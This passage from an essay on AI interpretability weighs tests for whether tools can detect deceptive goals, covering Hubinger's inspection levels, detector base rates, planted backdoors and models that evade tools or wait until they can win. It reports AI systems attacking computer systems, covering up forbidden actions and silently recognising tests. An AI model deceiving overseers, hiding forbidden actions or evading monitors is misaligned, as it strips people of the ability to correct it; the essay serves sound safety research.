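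Shared concepts would still help, because a system has to represent its goal using its own concepts of the world. In the essay's example, an AI whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible needs some representation of paperclips. If that representation is close to ours, researchers can find it. They would then have to show that the system is trying to produce paperclips and not merely representing them. The deception feature in Claude 3 Sonnet raised the same difficulty.

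A goal that people can read may also change in meaning. The essay describes how a system might revise a whole category, as people have done when they gave up an old theory. A model trained to protect human beings might develop a better theory of what a person is, then apply "human being" to different things or stop using the concept. Researchers who had read the goal correctly before the change would then need to notice that their description no longer fit.

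## Results that would show interpretability reaching the hard part

No published result shows whether people will be able to read the goals of a system much stronger than today's. Researchers have proposed intermediate milestones, but some are so vague that both sides could say the same result supports them. Each milestone therefore needs to be restated as a test that a method can fail.

### Milestones people have proposed

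In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger set out eight levels of progress, based on a distinction between best-case and worst-case inspection. In best-case inspection, researchers choose which part of the model to explain, such as what one attention head does, and can start with the easiest parts. In worst-case inspection, they have to answer a question about the whole model, such as whether anything in it is planning to deceive people, so they can't skip the difficult parts.

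| Level | What the tools can do | Kind of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain most of the main parts of a trained model | Best-case |
| 2 | Explain how those parts developed during training | Best-case |
| 3 | Stay accurate about a part when developers train on the tools' output | Best-case |
| 4 | Tell whether a property exists anywhere in a non-deceptive model | Worst-case |
| 5 | Explain how such a property developed | Worst-case |
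| 6 | Stay accurate about the whole non-deceptive model when developers train on the tools' output | Worst-case |
| 7 | Do the same as level 5 for a model that tries to evade the tools | Worst-case |
| 8 | Do the same as level 6 for a model that tries to evade the tools | Worst-case |

Hubinger calls a model deceptive only if it understands something about its training and plays along to look aligned. Levels 4 to 6 offer no guarantee about such a model, and a developer with only those tools couldn't tell whether their model was deceptive. Hubinger is slightly more hopeful about level 6 than Segerie is, because developers might use it to remove something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead. That works only if deception can't arise in some other way.

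Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 series of essays that the field should judge its tools as engineers would, by whether they help with practical tasks on shared benchmarks. Barez and colleagues describe four benchmarks. MIB has standard tasks for checking circuits and features, and AxBench measures how well a method steers a model towards a given concept. RAVEL tests whether a method can locate a concept by swapping activations between inputs. SAEBench tests sparse autoencoders on reconstruction and on tasks such as removing gender bias. People chose these tasks and concepts in advance, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a method can find alien concepts or unexpected goals.

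Barez and colleagues also propose judging every method on five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness: whether the parts that a method calls important really have the effects it claims.
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour those parts account for.
- Stability: whether the finding survives a new random seed, a small change of settings or a paraphrased prompt.
- Causal validity: whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
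- Human interpretability: whether people can use the explanation.

A method can do well on one measure and badly on a related one. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on a task, and still scores 0.81 when researchers switch off everything except one circuit. The circuit's sufficiency is 0.81/0.90, or 90 per cent. If the model scores 0.85 without the circuit, its necessity is only 1 − 0.85/0.90, or about 6 per cent, because other parts of the model can do the same job. If the task were a dangerous behaviour, removing the circuit would barely reduce it.

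#### Amodei's aim for 2027

The best-known target is in Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), which says Anthropic's goal is to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's forecast was less ambitious. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He suspected that even a small model had a billion or more features, in which case the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had captured at most about 3 per cent.

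According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company set itself a narrower goal in February 2026. By 1 October, it aimed to use interpretability in its alignment assessments in a way that added "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and it had moderate confidence of succeeding. On 19 October it retired the wider goal that contained this one and issued a public list of goals with no target for interpretability. Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards included evidence from interpretability, but this doesn't necessarily mean that interpretability found things behavioural tests had missed. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended.

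Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers can learn less from reading what a model writes. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in late 2026 Amodei also delayed training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, a very short time compared with his forecast of 5 to 10 years.

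None of these updates gives a detection rate. Anyone claiming to detect most problems would need one, and so far developers can measure it only on planted problems.

### Six tests, roughly in order of difficulty

#### Beating simpler methods in a fair comparison

Two groups of auditors could examine the same models with equal time, computing power and access to training data, but only one group would be allowed to look inside the models. Some of the models should have nothing wrong with them, and the auditors shouldn't know how many. Interpretability would pass this test if the group using it found more of the real problems, across many kinds, without raising more false alarms.

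Showing that an interpretability tool works better than the alternatives would take many audits. The best tool in AuditBench worked from outside the model and succeeded 58 per cent of the time. If a new interpretability tool succeeded 68 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 360 audits of each tool to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the difference wasn't luck.

Interpretability tools can easily win an unfair comparison. For example, an auditor with a sparse autoencoder may beat one who only chats with the model, but lose to one who has a helper to write hundreds of varied prompts. Interpretability tools have mostly done worse in fair comparisons so far, although Anthropic's verbaliser helped agents without access to the training data find one planted objective.

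#### Finding an unplanted problem first

One test is for an interpretability team to examine a new model and write down how it will misbehave, and in what circumstances, before anyone has seen it do so. Other people then create those circumstances. The team passes if the model misbehaves as described, and does so much more often than in similar situations the team didn't flag. The team should publish all its warnings, because if it issues a hundred, at least one will probably be right by chance.

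Explaining a failure afterwards is easier than finding an unknown problem before it shows in behaviour, because investigators know what they are looking for. Lindsey says such explanations are increasingly needed because Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This work is useful, but it starts after the behaviour has appeared, as it did when Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. The closest anyone has come to finding an unknown problem first is the discovery that Opus 4.6 recognised some tests without mentioning them, though the researchers were looking for this.

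Outside researchers may soon provide a better result. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and will assess whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Goodfire's researchers recorded a problem developing inside a model before the model's behaviour changed, that would be strong evidence that interpretability had reached the hard part.

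#### Predicting behaviour in a new situation

Barez and colleagues define a measure that suits this test well:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people predict a model's behaviour correctly 60 per cent of the time without an explanation and 75 per cent of the time with one, the explanation's utility is 0.15. A test of the hard part should be stricter. The people without the explanation should see examples of the model's past behaviour, since those alone might be enough to make good predictions. The situation they predict should also differ in kind from the ones researchers used to build the explanation. For instance, researchers might study a model while it does office work and predict what it will do when it comes across the password to the system that monitors it.

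High accuracy in predicting a model's behaviour can be meaningless. If a model refuses 95 per cent of the requests in a test, anyone who always predicts a refusal will be right 95 per cent of the time. Verbalisers may also predict behaviour by reconstructing the text the model was reading from its activations, then basing the prediction on that text. According to Barez and colleagues, recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and common. Researchers can check for this by giving the same text to another model that has no access to the activations, and counting only the verbaliser's improvement on that model's predictions.

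ARC's calculation of a ten-parameter network's error rate passed a tiny version of the test, and the predictions about Haiku's arithmetic were partly right. Neither result would satisfy Soares, who wants to know what a system would do with real power, and nobody can safely give a system that power to find out.

#### Putting a limit on what was missed

Here researchers have to make a claim about the whole model, as in Hubinger's worst-case inspection, but with a numerical limit. They might say that the model deceives its users on programming tasks less than one time in a million, then show that the parts they can't explain couldn't make the claim false.

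Explaining nearly everything in a model would not be enough to show that interpretability had reached the hard part. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, calling each a pole, and estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Mowshowitz discusses these claims in *I Can See Everything*.

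Cammarata thinks the field misread much of its evidence for superposition. In his account, a neuron usually starts by representing one idea and then comes to cover related cases. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Another, in an old image network, seemed to respond to both cats and cars until he noticed that it was detecting a V shape. If he is right, a full explanation of a large model is much more achievable than most researchers believed. Mowshowitz considers the work an important contribution but thinks the excitement about it was excessive, partly because the 90 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with the very low figures from earlier studies.

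Even if the audit is accurate, the unexplained 2 to 4 per cent of poles could account for far more than 2 to 4 per cent of the danger. We could also know what each neuron detects without knowing what thousands of them do together. The best real limit so far is the one Yip and colleagues proved for a single layer of a network that adds.

Researchers can get a weaker limit from statistics. If a detector catches all 300 deceptive episodes in a test, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of episodes like those. But a developer also has to worry about episodes unlike those in the test.

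#### What a good detector supports

Suppose that a detector catches 95 per cent of deceptive episodes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. A company uses it on a model that is deceptive in 1 episode out of 10,000. In a million episodes, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

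Of the 10,094 flagged episodes, 95 are deceptive, or about 1 in 106. A single flag is therefore poor grounds for withdrawing a model but a good reason to look more closely. Reviewers could find 95 of the 100 deceptive episodes by reading about 1 per cent of the material, provided they recognised the deception. Reading the flagged episodes at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours.

A second detector with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. About 90 deceptive episodes and 100 honest ones would be flagged by both detectors, so nearly half of the episodes flagged twice would be deceptive. Two probes trained on the same activations would probably share many of their mistakes, so the second would help less.

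The company couldn't tell from the number of flags alone whether its model was deceptive at all. If the model never deceived anyone, the detector would still flag about 10,000 episodes, and chance would typically move that total up or down by about 100. The 100 deceptive episodes add only 94 flags, which is within that variation.

Passing the test lowers the probability that an episode is deceptive from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 198,000. This is reassuring about one ordinary episode, but it does not prove that deception is absent, because five deceptive episodes also passed and a single one could do serious harm.

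The 95 per cent catch rate would most likely come from a test on planted deception. If the detector caught only half of the deception that arose by itself, 50 of the 100 deceptive episodes would pass. The misses may also be spread unevenly. A detector that catches every case of nineteen kinds of deception and none of a twentieth has a catch rate of 95 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each. If a model uses only the twentieth kind, the detector will never catch it.

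#### Learning a concept from superhuman work

One such test would repeat the AlphaZero experiment in mathematics. Researchers would extract a concept from a model and teach it to experts. The experiment succeeds if these experts solve new problems better than equally skilled experts who only studied the model's proofs. Repeating the extraction with a different random seed should also produce the same concept, because otherwise it may come from the extraction method rather than the model.

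A description of the concept, however fluent, would have to help the people who read it, and specialists would have to check that it wasn't an old idea under a new name. The nearest result is still the four grandmasters' improvement, which was measured without a comparison group.

#### Surviving training against the tool

Hubinger gives the example of a tool that detects that a model cares about gold coins. If developers train the model until the tool stops detecting this, the model may have stopped caring about gold coins or may only have become harder to read.

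To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need a way to check for the behaviour without relying on the tool. They could plant a bad behaviour in a model with a trigger known only to them, train the model against the tool until the tool finds nothing, and then try the trigger. The tool passes if, across many models and several training methods, the behaviour is gone whenever the tool indicates that it is. Good behaviour on ordinary tests is weak evidence that the planted behaviour is gone, because a model that still had it would do equally well on them.

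In 2022, Hubinger saw essentially no progress on this problem, even for single parts of a model. He suggested training a small model until all its attention heads looked like simple copying heads on some measure, then checking whether it had found ways to do other things that the measure missed. The closest result since then is the verbaliser's success with the planted model, though that model had learned only to deny its objective, not to fool a verbaliser.

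Hubinger thinks a model that tries to fool the tool would be harder still. Training changes a network in small steps that researchers might be able to follow, but a deceptive model could decide to behave well until something very strange happened, without knowing how its own thoughts are stored. He acknowledges the counterargument that training can alter the weights directly and uses far more computing power than the model does when it runs.

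### Whether success would carry over to superhuman systems

A critic could accept that the methods passed all of these tests and still expect them to fail later, because researchers would have run nearly all the tests on systems that people can still check and stop. Soares's mock dictator illustrates this weakness. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

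Tests can also lose their value between ordinary generations of models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next. Similarly, a detector that works on one model's activations might fail on its successor's.

Defenders can reply that this makes the charge impossible to test. If every failure on today's models counts against interpretability, and every success only means that today's models are easy, no result could count against the critics until a superhuman system exists. It would also be odd to accuse researchers of avoiding the hard part if the hard part is a kind of mind nobody can study yet.

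The reply is only partly right. An engineer may well be right to doubt that a bridge will hold ten times its heaviest load so far, even though smaller loads can't prove it. Failing an easy test is also stronger evidence about how a method will do on a hard test than passing the easy one is. But the critics can't treat failures as evidence and successes as irrelevant. Suppose a critic is 90 per cent sure the methods won't work on superhuman systems. The critic gives methods that would work an 80 per cent chance of passing some test today, and methods that wouldn't a 40 per cent chance. A failure should then raise the critic's confidence that the methods won't work to about 96 per cent, and a pass should lower it to about 82 per cent.

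At least one leading critic may reason this way. After Cammarata published his results, an OpenAI employee joked that even Yudkowsky would have to lower his estimate of the chance of doom. The blogger Mowshowitz interpreted Yudkowsky's reaction as lowering it slightly. That is only one person's interpretation, but a slight change is what we would expect from these numbers after one encouraging result.

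Critics and defenders could also test part of their disagreement directly. Researchers could fix a tool's design, apply it to each new generation of models, and ask both sides to write down in advance where they expect it to fail. Catch rates of 90, 88 and 86 per cent over three generations would favour the defenders, while a drop to 40 per cent would favour the critics. OpenAI has found something similar on a smaller scale when comparing tests with real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The test rates therefore didn't match the rates in use, but models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in use.

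A steady trend would still not rule out the critics' worst case, in which a model waits to act until it can win. Unless the tools could detect that it was waiting, such a model would look the same as a trustworthy one in every generation before it could win.
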